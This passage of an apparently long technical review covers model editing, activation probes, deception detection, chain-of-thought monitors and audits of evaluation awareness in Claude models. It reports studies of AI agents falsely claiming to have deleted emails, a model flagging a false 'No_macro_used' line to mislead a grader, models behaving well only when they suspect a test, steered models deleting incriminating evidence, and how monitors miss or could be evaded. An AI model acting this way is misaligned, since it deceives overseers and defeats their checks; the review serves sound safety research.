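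On their account, a model recalls a fact in two stages. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", early MLP layers add information about Rome to the vector for "Colosseum". Later components extract that information and turn it into the next word. These affect the output directly, so methods that measure effects on the output tend to select them. If an engineer edits only the later components, the model may complete the sentence with "Paris" but still choose "Rome" in a multiple-choice question, which can use a different extraction route. Editing the early MLP layers, where the lookup happens, should change both answers.

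Guo and colleagues tested this on facts about which sport an athlete plays, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the sport and selected the MLP layers where the probe's accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give a different sport, and compared this with fine-tuning the same number of parameters selected by other methods or at random.

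All the methods received the same training prompts, but only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher than that of any other method. To test whether the old facts were still present, Guo and colleagues retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes also showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing.

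The advantage was smaller elsewhere. When the edit changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most choices of location worked about equally well. The relearning result comes from one task, because on the others the facts were too easy or too hard to relearn after any edit. On a more varied set of facts, the researchers found the lookup layers by tracing paths through the extraction components, and edits to those layers again transferred best to multiple-choice questions. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to sports.

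### Locations that change during training

Localization describes a model before anyone changes it. ROME changes one matrix in a single step, but fine-tuning takes many steps, and the model's internal organization can change along the way. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, during fine-tuning. At each stage they measured the causal effect of every connection and added up how much these effects had changed since the start.

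The circuits changed considerably, even for tasks that the model already did well. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference between skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and factual knowledge, which the MLPs store more stably.

They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its accuracy on science questions. Updating only the 800 parameter matrices in the original arithmetic circuit worked better than updating everything, but updating 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLPs worked about as well. The benefit seems to come from changing fewer parameters. With larger circuits, updating the located matrices worked better than updating random ones, perhaps because a larger circuit is more likely to include the matrices that become important later.

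Chen and colleagues think localization has looked useful because researchers mostly test it on factual knowledge, whose circuits move less. Their own comparison supports this only weakly, because the gap between located and random components was larger for facts than for a skill, but small for both. When they made a model unlearn biology facts, the forgetting score was 0.736 for the located components and 0.716 for random ones. For the skill, continuing repeated patterns, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

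A better test was to fine-tune the whole model, find the circuit in the result, and then start again from the original model, updating only that circuit. This clearly improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. The result suggests that the circuit found before fine-tuning was a poor guide because it no longer matched the model after fine-tuning, and that location can matter when the circuit is correctly identified. The method isn't practical, since it requires a full training run to find out where to train.

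### What separates the cases

The main difference is what researchers count as a successful change. If the model only has to give a new answer to a familiar kind of prompt, edits at many locations will work, and the search for an edit can compensate for a poor choice of location. Location matters more when the change also has to hold for a new question format or survive retraining. Rewording the prompt may be too easy a test. Hase and colleagues also scored paraphrased prompts and still found no link between tracing results and editing success, whereas Guo and colleagues saw the largest differences when they switched to multiple choice.

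A localization method also has to suit the intended intervention. Causal tracing, like any restoring patch, can succeed far downstream of where the information enters. An engineer needs the earlier site to remove a fact, but may prefer a later one if the goal is only to change the output, provided that the model's bias towards its current output is weak enough to overcome.

Knowing exactly where a behaviour is located is of limited use if the same weights serve other purposes. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. With each method, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge.

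These distinctions explain many of the results after the fact, but they don't yet give a rule for predicting new ones. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained models from five families to avoid mistakes that a human overseer had corrected, and compared updates to a causally located band of layers with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. In a Qwen model, the local version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left the overseer with slightly more to correct (0.225 against 0.205) but did less damage to behaviour that was already good. Results in the other families were mixed, and the paper's two proposed rules for predicting when the local version would do better both failed.

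## What monitoring requires

A monitor only has to predict when a behaviour or state is present and raise an alarm, so it arguably needs no causal evidence.

1. A monitor succeeds if its alarms match the cases of the behaviour.
2. A signal can match those cases without contributing to them, for instance because the same feature of the input produces both.
3. Necessity, sufficiency and controllability all concern what would happen if someone changed a component. A monitor can therefore succeed by reading a component that has none of these properties.

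The coordinate $d$ from the two-dimensional patching example shows that the second step is possible. An alarm that sounds when $d$ is positive detects every run on input A, even though no later layer reads $d$.

The argument is valid, but it covers only the inputs on which the match holds. The alarm fails if a new kind of input leads the model to answer A while $d$ is negative, and nothing in the mechanism makes this unlikely.

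### What causal claims would add

Suppose a monitor sounds whenever component $C$ is active, meaning that $C(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and suppose it reads $C$ correctly. As before, the behaviour is present when $m(x)>0$. Two short proofs use the fact that setting a component to the value it already has changes nothing:

$$m(x;\,C\leftarrow C(x)) = m(x).$$

The first proof shows that the monitor misses no case of the behaviour if an active $C$ is necessary in every case. Necessity here means that whenever $m(x)>0$, setting $C$ to any inactive value $r\le\tau$ gives $m(x;\,C\leftarrow r)\le 0$. If the monitor missed a case, some input $x$ would have $m(x)>0$ and $C(x)\le\tau$. Necessity with $r=C(x)$ would then give $m(x;\,C\leftarrow C(x))\le 0$. This contradicts $m(x)>0$, because setting $C$ to the value it already has leaves $m(x)$ unchanged.

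The second proof assumes that an active $C$ is sufficient on every input, meaning that $m(x;\,C\leftarrow v)>0$ for every $x$ and every $v>\tau$. When the monitor raises an alarm, $C(x)>\tau$. Taking $v=C(x)$ gives $m(x)>0$, so the behaviour is present and the alarm is not false.

A monitor that reads an activation can catch every case of a behavior even if the activation is not necessary for it, and can avoid false alarms even if the activation is not sufficient. In the two-head model, suppose a monitor predicts answer A whenever $a_1$ exceeds 3. Since $a_1$ is 5 on input A and 1 on input B, the monitor is right on both inputs at either offset. It therefore misses no cases and raises no false alarms, although $a_1$ is not necessary at $b=-4$ and not sufficient at $b=-8$.

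A monitor can be useless if the part it tracks is only necessary or only sufficient for an answer. The gate $g$ is necessary for answer A under zero ablation, but it equals 1 on both inputs, so an alarm that sounds when $g$ is positive will sound on both. The part $c$ is sufficient for answer A whenever it exceeds 2, but it is 0 on both inputs, so an alarm set at 2 will not sound on either.

The proofs also need stronger premises than most experiments establish. Replacing a component's activation with its average shows only that its value in those cases differs from the average. Restoring a clean activation in matched pairs doesn't show that every active value would produce the behaviour on every input. Researchers can count the monitor's mistakes on the prompts they have tested, so causal evidence is useful only if the causal relation extends to new inputs better than the correlation does.

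### Signals that researchers can read but not steer with

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between reading a model's internal state and changing it, using Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model. They asked it questions about 50 things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 that do. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUC (area under the curve) of 1.000. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the model invented answers to about 70% of the questions about things that don't exist.

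They then compared a direction that detects fake entities with one that makes the model refuse to answer. They built both from the model's final matrix, which contains a direction for promoting each token. The refusal direction promotes openings such as "No" and "cannot" over openings such as "Yes" and "The". The detection direction promotes cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "Paris", and separates fake entities from real ones almost perfectly. The two directions were about 83 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.12), so moving one unit along the detection direction moves only 0.12 units along the refusal direction.

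A second detection direction, the difference between average activations on fake and real entities, had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Steering along this detection direction made the model invent more.

Output format gave a contrasting result. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped its answer in code-fence marks. One direction, which promotes an opening brace over a fence, distinguished the two formats, and adding enough of it removed the fences from every answer. The angle between the detection and control directions is zero here only because they are the same vector. When Galeone and colleagues built a format detector from activations instead, it was nearly perpendicular to the control direction, even though format is easy to steer.

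The paper concludes that the angle between the detection and steering directions doesn't predict whether a behaviour is steerable. Many directions can detect the same thing, as Jiang's refitted probes also showed, and the two detection directions for fake entities had a cosine of only 0.11. Whether the steering direction could also detect the behaviour was a better predictor. The format direction had a detection AUC of about 1, and the refusal direction only about 0.7.

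The paper's title overstates the failure of control. Steering along the first detection direction lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to 40% without making the model refuse any real question. In a smaller test with 20 fake entities, it raised refusals from 60% to 85%. Steering along the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it had a similar effect, raising refusals to 80%. The second direction is stronger evidence of a gap between detection and control, because it detected perfectly but steering along it had the opposite of the intended effect.

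These results also depend on what the monitor is for. The probe made no mistakes in detecting fake entities, but if it were used to warn that the model is inventing facts about them, it would raise a false alarm whenever Gemma refuses to answer. In the same study, Llama 3.2-1B refused to answer about every fake entity, so for that model every such alarm would be false.

#### Different layers for reading and steering

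A monitor and a steering vector may also work best at different layers. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this on emotion in three models that take text, sound and images. At each layer, they measured how well a linear probe identified the emotion in an input and how far steering changed the emotion of the generated text, as judged by a separate classifier.

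| Model | Layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

In Qwen, steering towards joy at layer 27 (counting from zero) raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at four middle layers together raised it by 0.55, which the paper presents as a 26-fold gap, but this compares four layers with one. Steering only at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. Even that ratio is uncertain, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero.

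The gap matters less for monitoring than for steering. The probe on Qwen had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering worked best, so a monitor could use that layer with little loss of accuracy. Across layers, probing accuracy and steering effect were positively correlated in all three models (0.36 to 0.55). MiniCPM is weak evidence about where steering works, because steering several of its middle layers together had no reliable effect.

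Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to timing. The word for the emotion jumps to the top of the model's predictions at layer 23, so an intervention at layer 27 comes after the next word has been determined. A monitor can still read the emotion at layer 27.

#### A readable signal that doesn't predict the choice

In behavioural economics, the realization effect is people's tendency to take more risk after a paper loss, which they could still win back, than after a loss they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They used 756 matched pairs of prompts to build a difference-of-averages direction at layer 18. This direction separated new prompts of the two kinds, including a set that another model had written.

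The researchers then steered the model along this direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs with steering towards "settled" and by 12 francs with steering the other way, so reversing the direction didn't reverse the effect. Only about three quarters of the prompts gave usable answers both with and without steering. The same kind of steering also barely changed the model's answer when the researchers asked it directly whether an outcome was settled, so the intervention may have been too weak or too local to test whether the model uses the distinction.

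We learn more about monitoring from their analysis without steering. Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher along the direction went with a wager 84 francs larger. After they controlled for the prompts' subject, amounts and other features, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. A monitor for large wagers could have used the 84-franc relation, but only while the mix of prompts stayed the same.

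*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that the sparse autoencoder features most aligned with a truth probe differed from those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Changing features that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's reading.

### How well probes detect deception

AUC summarizes how well a detector ranks cases, but deploying a monitor requires choosing a threshold. The useful figures at that threshold are the recall (the share of real cases the monitor catches) and the false-alarm rate.

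*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both in AI agents doing everyday tasks such as sorting email and returning purchases. The researchers put the agents under pressure, for example with a conflicting order from a manager, and compared the agents' reports with their actions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

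The researchers fed transcripts of Gemini's runs to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than Gemini's. Nothing inside GLM can be necessary or sufficient for what Gemini had already written, yet the probe for false claims reached an AUC of 0.979. This strongly supports the view that a correlate can predict behavior without causing it.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Share of 37 runs with false claims caught |
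|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

These false-alarm rates are for single turns, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn runs ($1-0.98^{16}$). If 100 of 10,000 runs contained false claims, the monitor would catch about 57 of them and also flag about 2,700 honest runs. False alarms probably cluster within runs, which would lower that number, but an AUC of 0.979 doesn't guarantee a usable alarm.

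Probes' performance drops more when the deception differs from their training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced a probe that many later studies have tested. They gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, to act as an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the original probe had AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading.

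Natarajan and colleagues retested the method in Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets and found an average AUC of 0.689. The AUC was 0.984 when the model was prompted to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations contained the information, but the original examples had trained the probe to detect the wrong feature.

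Across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. The best single probe for general use averaged 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose them by looking at the test results, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

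Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even sharper failure in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. One linear probe had these scores on four kinds of lie, reading at about two thirds of the model's depth:

| What the model lies about | AUC of the transferred probe | AUC of a probe trained on that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A property of itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
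| A multiple-choice answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column also read the model's response to a follow-up question, so the two columns differ in more than training data. An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Reversing its output would give 0.87, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled examples of this kind of lie. More complex probes did not reliably fix the problem.

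### Probes in a production system

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect a property of the user's prompt, which is easier to label than a model's intention to deceive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, including how the probes fail on unfamiliar inputs.

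The simplest probe tested scores each token with a linear function and averages the scores over the prompt. After being trained and having its threshold set on short prompts, it missed 13.69% of new short attacks, but 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts full of ordinary code.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss an attack in a long prompt. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack each score $+10$ and every other token scores $-1$. With 900 other tokens, the average is $(1000-900)/1000=+0.1$, so a threshold of zero catches the attack. With 99,900 others, the average is $(1000-99{,}900)/100{,}000\approx-0.99$, and the probe misses it. Using the highest value of a moving average would catch the attack in both cases. But a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce one high value, so this method produces more false alarms.

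| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 11.37% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Probe with weighted ten-token windows | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
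| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The two linear probes are trained the same way but combine the token scores differently. A causal test of the direction they read would not have revealed this problem.

The window probe, which the researchers selected for further study, caught 97% of the long attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1.23%. Its overall error was close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe missed over 40% of the disguised attacks and flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it is less reliable on these requests than on ordinary traffic.

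### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read that text instead of the model's activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report one case where they had causal evidence but the monitor failed, and another where the monitor worked but they had not located a mechanism.

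In the first case, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Probes could predict from its activations whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability, though a classifier given only the text did about as well. Mean-ablating the probe's direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The direction seems to affect the verdict, but the statistical evidence is borderline ($p=0.051$).

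The monitor was a jury of three language models. It received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its ratings were right 42% of the time, compared with 53% if it had rated every analysis "correct". In one case, all three models accepted an explanation of a buffer overflow that could not occur. Two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

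This result doesn't contradict the proofs, because the jury never read the direction the researchers had tested, and its task was to judge whether the analysis was right, not whether the model had identified a flaw. The result does show that causal evidence about one component is no evidence for a monitor that reads something else.

In the second case, prompts claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and the model sometimes followed the expert. A monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly, including 11 in which the model had changed its answer. This score is less impressive because the monitor had access to the correct answer, and a rule that checked only the final answer would also have classified all 22 correctly. Seven patching tests failed to locate a compact part of the model that carried the expert's influence. The monitor worked even though no one had found such a part,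 but the failed search doesn't show that none exists.

Reasoning text can be necessary for a model's answer and still omit information a monitor needs. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) count the text as necessary if the model would give the target answer less than 1% of the time without it. They test whether the text mentions facts that influenced the answer. If a model gives a certain diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, they infer that sex influenced at least $(0.5-0.4)/0.5$, or 20%, of the diagnoses given when sex was included.

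On a difficult medical task, this lower bound was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for another clinical attribute, counting only correct answers that needed the reasoning. The reasoning text almost never mentioned either influence. These results suggest that a model may need the text for one step, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's sex affects the answer separately. In that case, the text is necessary for the answer but not for the influence that the monitor is looking for.

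### Whether causes make sturdier monitors

If a model's answer depends on a component, one might expect that component to remain informative on unfamiliar inputs, while a correlate could easily become uninformative. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, including indirect object identification, after changes to the inputs such as added typing errors or a different language.

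The strongest method tested for predicting whether a model will answer a new input correctly starts from a variable that the model is known to use, such as the position of the right name. It copies the variable's value from the new input into runs on inputs that the model answers correctly. If the output changes as expected from the known mechanism, the method predicts a correct answer. It worked best on 8 of 10 tests under distribution shift. But it needs several extra runs for each input and intervenes in all of them, so its success doesn't show that reading a causal variable without intervening is enough for monitoring.

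A fairer test is to train the same kind of probe at different places. Averaged over the ten shifted tests, the AUC was 0.78 for probes on causal variables, 0.71 for probes on the last token of the prompt, and 0.68 for probes on the remaining, non-causal part of the activations. On familiar inputs, probes on causal variables and on the last token scored the same on four of the five tasks. Causal variables therefore seem to give somewhat more robust monitors. However, this advantage may not carry over to detecting deception, because these tasks have at least partly known mechanisms and a right answer is easier to define than deception.

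Huang and colleagues found that some causal variables, represented in early layers, strongly affected the output but poorly predicted whether an answer would be right. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. Such a component resembles the gate $g$.

A component can also remain a reliable monitor when its causal effect weakens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a feature that indicates whether a particular name is the indirect object. On reworded prompts, ablating the feature had less effect on the model's output, but its AUC as a detector stayed at 1.00.

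Redundancy poses a more general problem. In the two-head model at $b=-4$, a monitor that reads $a_1$ classifies inputs A and B correctly, and $a_1$ is a real cause of the answer. But if a new input gives $a_1=1$ and $a_2=5$, the score is $1+5-4=+2$, so the model answers A and the monitor does not flag it. A monitor that reads the sum $a_1+a_2$ would avoid this error, because the model answers A exactly when the sum exceeds 4. Both routes pass through the sum, so it is both necessary and sufficient.

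Monitoring a point that every route to the behavior passes through is safer than monitoring a single cause. The final residual stream is always such a point, but a monitor there has little advantage over one that reads the output. Finding an earlier point requires evidence about combinations of components, which ablating one component at a time doesn't provide.

The same consideration applies if a model comes under pressure to evade its monitor. If the monitor tracks something that only correlates with the behaviour, the model could lose it and keep the behaviour. This would be impossible if every route to the behaviour required the monitored component. Evidence that the component is necessary on ordinary inputs does not establish this, because the model may have another route that it does not use on those inputs.

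## What auditing requires

An auditor wants to know how a model will behave in situations outside the audit. Suppose an AI agent could delete incriminating files but declines to, and the auditor suspects that it declined only because it recognised that it was being tested. This suspicion raises four questions, each needing different evidence.

| Question | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model recognise a test? | Detection | A reading of the activations that tracks this recognition on similar inputs |
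| Did the recognition contribute to this refusal? | Necessity on this input | The refusal disappears when the auditor removes the recognition from this run |
| What would the model do without it? | The outcome of a selective and complete intervention | Removal of the recognition, and nothing else, wherever it affects behaviour |
| Is nothing else at work? | Absence | More than any single intervention can supply |

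A yes to the second question is easier to establish than a no. If removing the recognition doesn't stop the refusal, the recognition may still have contributed to it alongside another sufficient reason, as either head does in the two-head model at $b=-4$.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters to auditors because most of their evidence comes from tests.

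### Reading whether a model recognises a test

Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. To find recognition that a model doesn't put into words, researchers have to read its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models that translate activations into text and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), they describe how a verbalizer (AV) turns an activation $h$ into a short explanation $z$, from which a reconstructor (AR) tries to recover $h$. Training minimizes the average error

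$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h).$$

An explanation scores well if it carries enough information to rebuild the activation. The score does not reward truth or readability, so the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries to keep the text readable. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The explanations still contain invented details, but their broad themes are more reliable, especially when a claim recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

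Nobody can look up what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings change when the belief should change. They read 50 random tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and counted a response as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 explanations indicated one.

- On ordinary coding work, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
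- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.
- Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction.

These checks can be used to compare conditions but not to estimate absolute rates. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number that openly mentioned a test, apparently because it covers only 50 of several thousand tokens and can miss the relevant passage.

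Anthropic used the same kind of verbalizer on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that 7.6% of turns in simulated audits showed evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, only seven showed evaluation awareness.

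Translating a model's activations into words can suggest what it is reasoning about, but doesn't show whether that reasoning affects its output. In one training run, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used them anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its script. The verbalizer's explanations of the model's activations described a trick to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model wrote.

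Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on Opus 4.6 in a toy setting. They asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the verbalizer's explanations to say that even numbers incurred a penalty, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. Odd answers became much more common, and adding a random vector instead had less effect. The information about the reward therefore contributed to the even answers, although the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

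### Removing the recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers asked the second question about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company released in September 2025. They used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios where the model could do something unethical and apparently get away with it. The model openly mentioned a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for this model describes fourteen vectors that might represent the recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. The researchers chose four of these because they had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one for "fake or suspicious content" and one for fictional content. They found the other six less systematically, such as by looking for features active when the model mentioned a test. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of prompts. For example,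 the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

The researchers then steered the model away from each vector in turn, at every token. They adjusted the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't seriously degrade the text, and excluded garbled transcripts.

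| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves under the most effective vector | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, all fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often, but most either raised the rate of misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or did not raise it. Steering away from ten random features of the same length reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misbehaviour.

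The honeypot runs always used the most likely next token, so each prompt had one answer with steering and one without. If only the steered model misbehaves on a prompt, that comes close to showing necessity on that input, except that steering shifts the activation by a fixed amount instead of removing a component's contribution.

In one such scenario, the model plays a company assistant that has been leaking proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose the leak, but a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the evidence without a log entry. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from a vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition of the test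 contributed to the refusal. The run shows only that the refusal depended on whatever the vector encodes, and separate evidence is needed to show that the vector encodes recognition of a test.

A successful intervention also doesn't show how much the model's recognition of tests varies in ordinary use. Anthropic collected 1,000 unsteered runs from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among runs that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so these features explain little of why some runs misbehaved and others didn't.

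The same question applies to a model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that removed passages showing awareness of being evaluated from a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour then increased, so those passages seem to have contributed to the good behaviour.

### Later models

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on later models, with several changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the researchers steered all layers at once, using four vectors built from contrasting prompts. They set the strength to a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, which was about the highest strength that didn't make the model produce odd text. The control vectors also came from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about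 a train leaving it. For Mythos Preview, the researchers used three vectors, which represented recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed.

*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, a page of posts on the forum LessWrong, compares the results across models. The table shows the rate of misaligned behaviour in automated audits, in which another AI model invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour.

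| Model | Unsteered | Steered away from the most effective vector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The scenarios changed between models, and the experiments on the last two used early versions, so small differences between rows mean little. But the third audit question matters because, without steering, Opus 4.6 looks a third less likely to misbehave than Opus 4.5, while with steering the two are about equal. Anthropic had pointed out that Sonnet 4.5 with steering misbehaved no more often than the older Sonnet 4 without it. The LessWrong post argues that steered models should be compared with other steered models, which seems right if the aim is to estimate how each behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. However, choosing the most effective of several vectors biases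 the steered figures upwards.

The kind of misbehaviour matters as well as the rate. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, steering mainly increased cooperation with harmful requests. In three more elaborate scenarios, including the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 still almost never misbehaved, even where steering made it mention a test much less often. In Opus 4.7, according to the same post, unprompted deception rose the most. The transcripts included invented data and a claim to be human, though such cases remained rare.

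Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The LessWrong page discusses incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during cybersecurity tests, sometimes apparently because they thought the targets were simulated. It cites several reports of earlier models expressing similar false beliefs while trying to succeed at a task, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. If recognising a test improves behaviour in some scenarios and worsens it in others, the effects can cancel out in an average, so auditors need the results for individual scenarios.

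### From a steered test to behaviour in deployment

To infer from these experiments what a model would do if it didn't suspect a test, an auditor needs three premises:

1. The vector alters only the belief that this is a test.
2. The intervention covers every route by which that belief affects behaviour.
3. The unnatural activations that steering produces don't themselves cause the misbehaviour.

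A small example shows what happens when one of the first two fails. Suppose a model behaves well when

$$s=e_1+e_2+c+b>0.$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two traces of the belief, each equal to 2 in a test and 0 in deployment. $c=3$ represents the model's recognition that an action is harmful, and $b$, which is negative, represents pressure to finish the task. With $b=-4$, the score is $2+2+3-4=+3$ in a test and $0+0+3-4=-1$ in deployment, so the model behaves well only in tests. An auditor who removes only $e_1$ in a test gets $0+2+3-4=+1$ and wrongly expects good behaviour in deployment.

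With $b=-2$, the score in deployment is $0+0+3-2=+1$, so the model behaves well there too. But suppose the auditor's vector removes both traces of the belief and also lowers $c$ by 2. The score is then $0+0+1-2=-1$, and the auditor wrongly expects misbehaviour. An incomplete intervention can hide a problem and an unselective one can suggest a problem that doesn't exist, so the measured increase in misbehaviour can be smaller or larger than the true increase.

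#### Other content in the vector

Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with a tendency towards ethical behaviour. It considers this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because the contrasting prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct and the features' labels don't suggest ethics.

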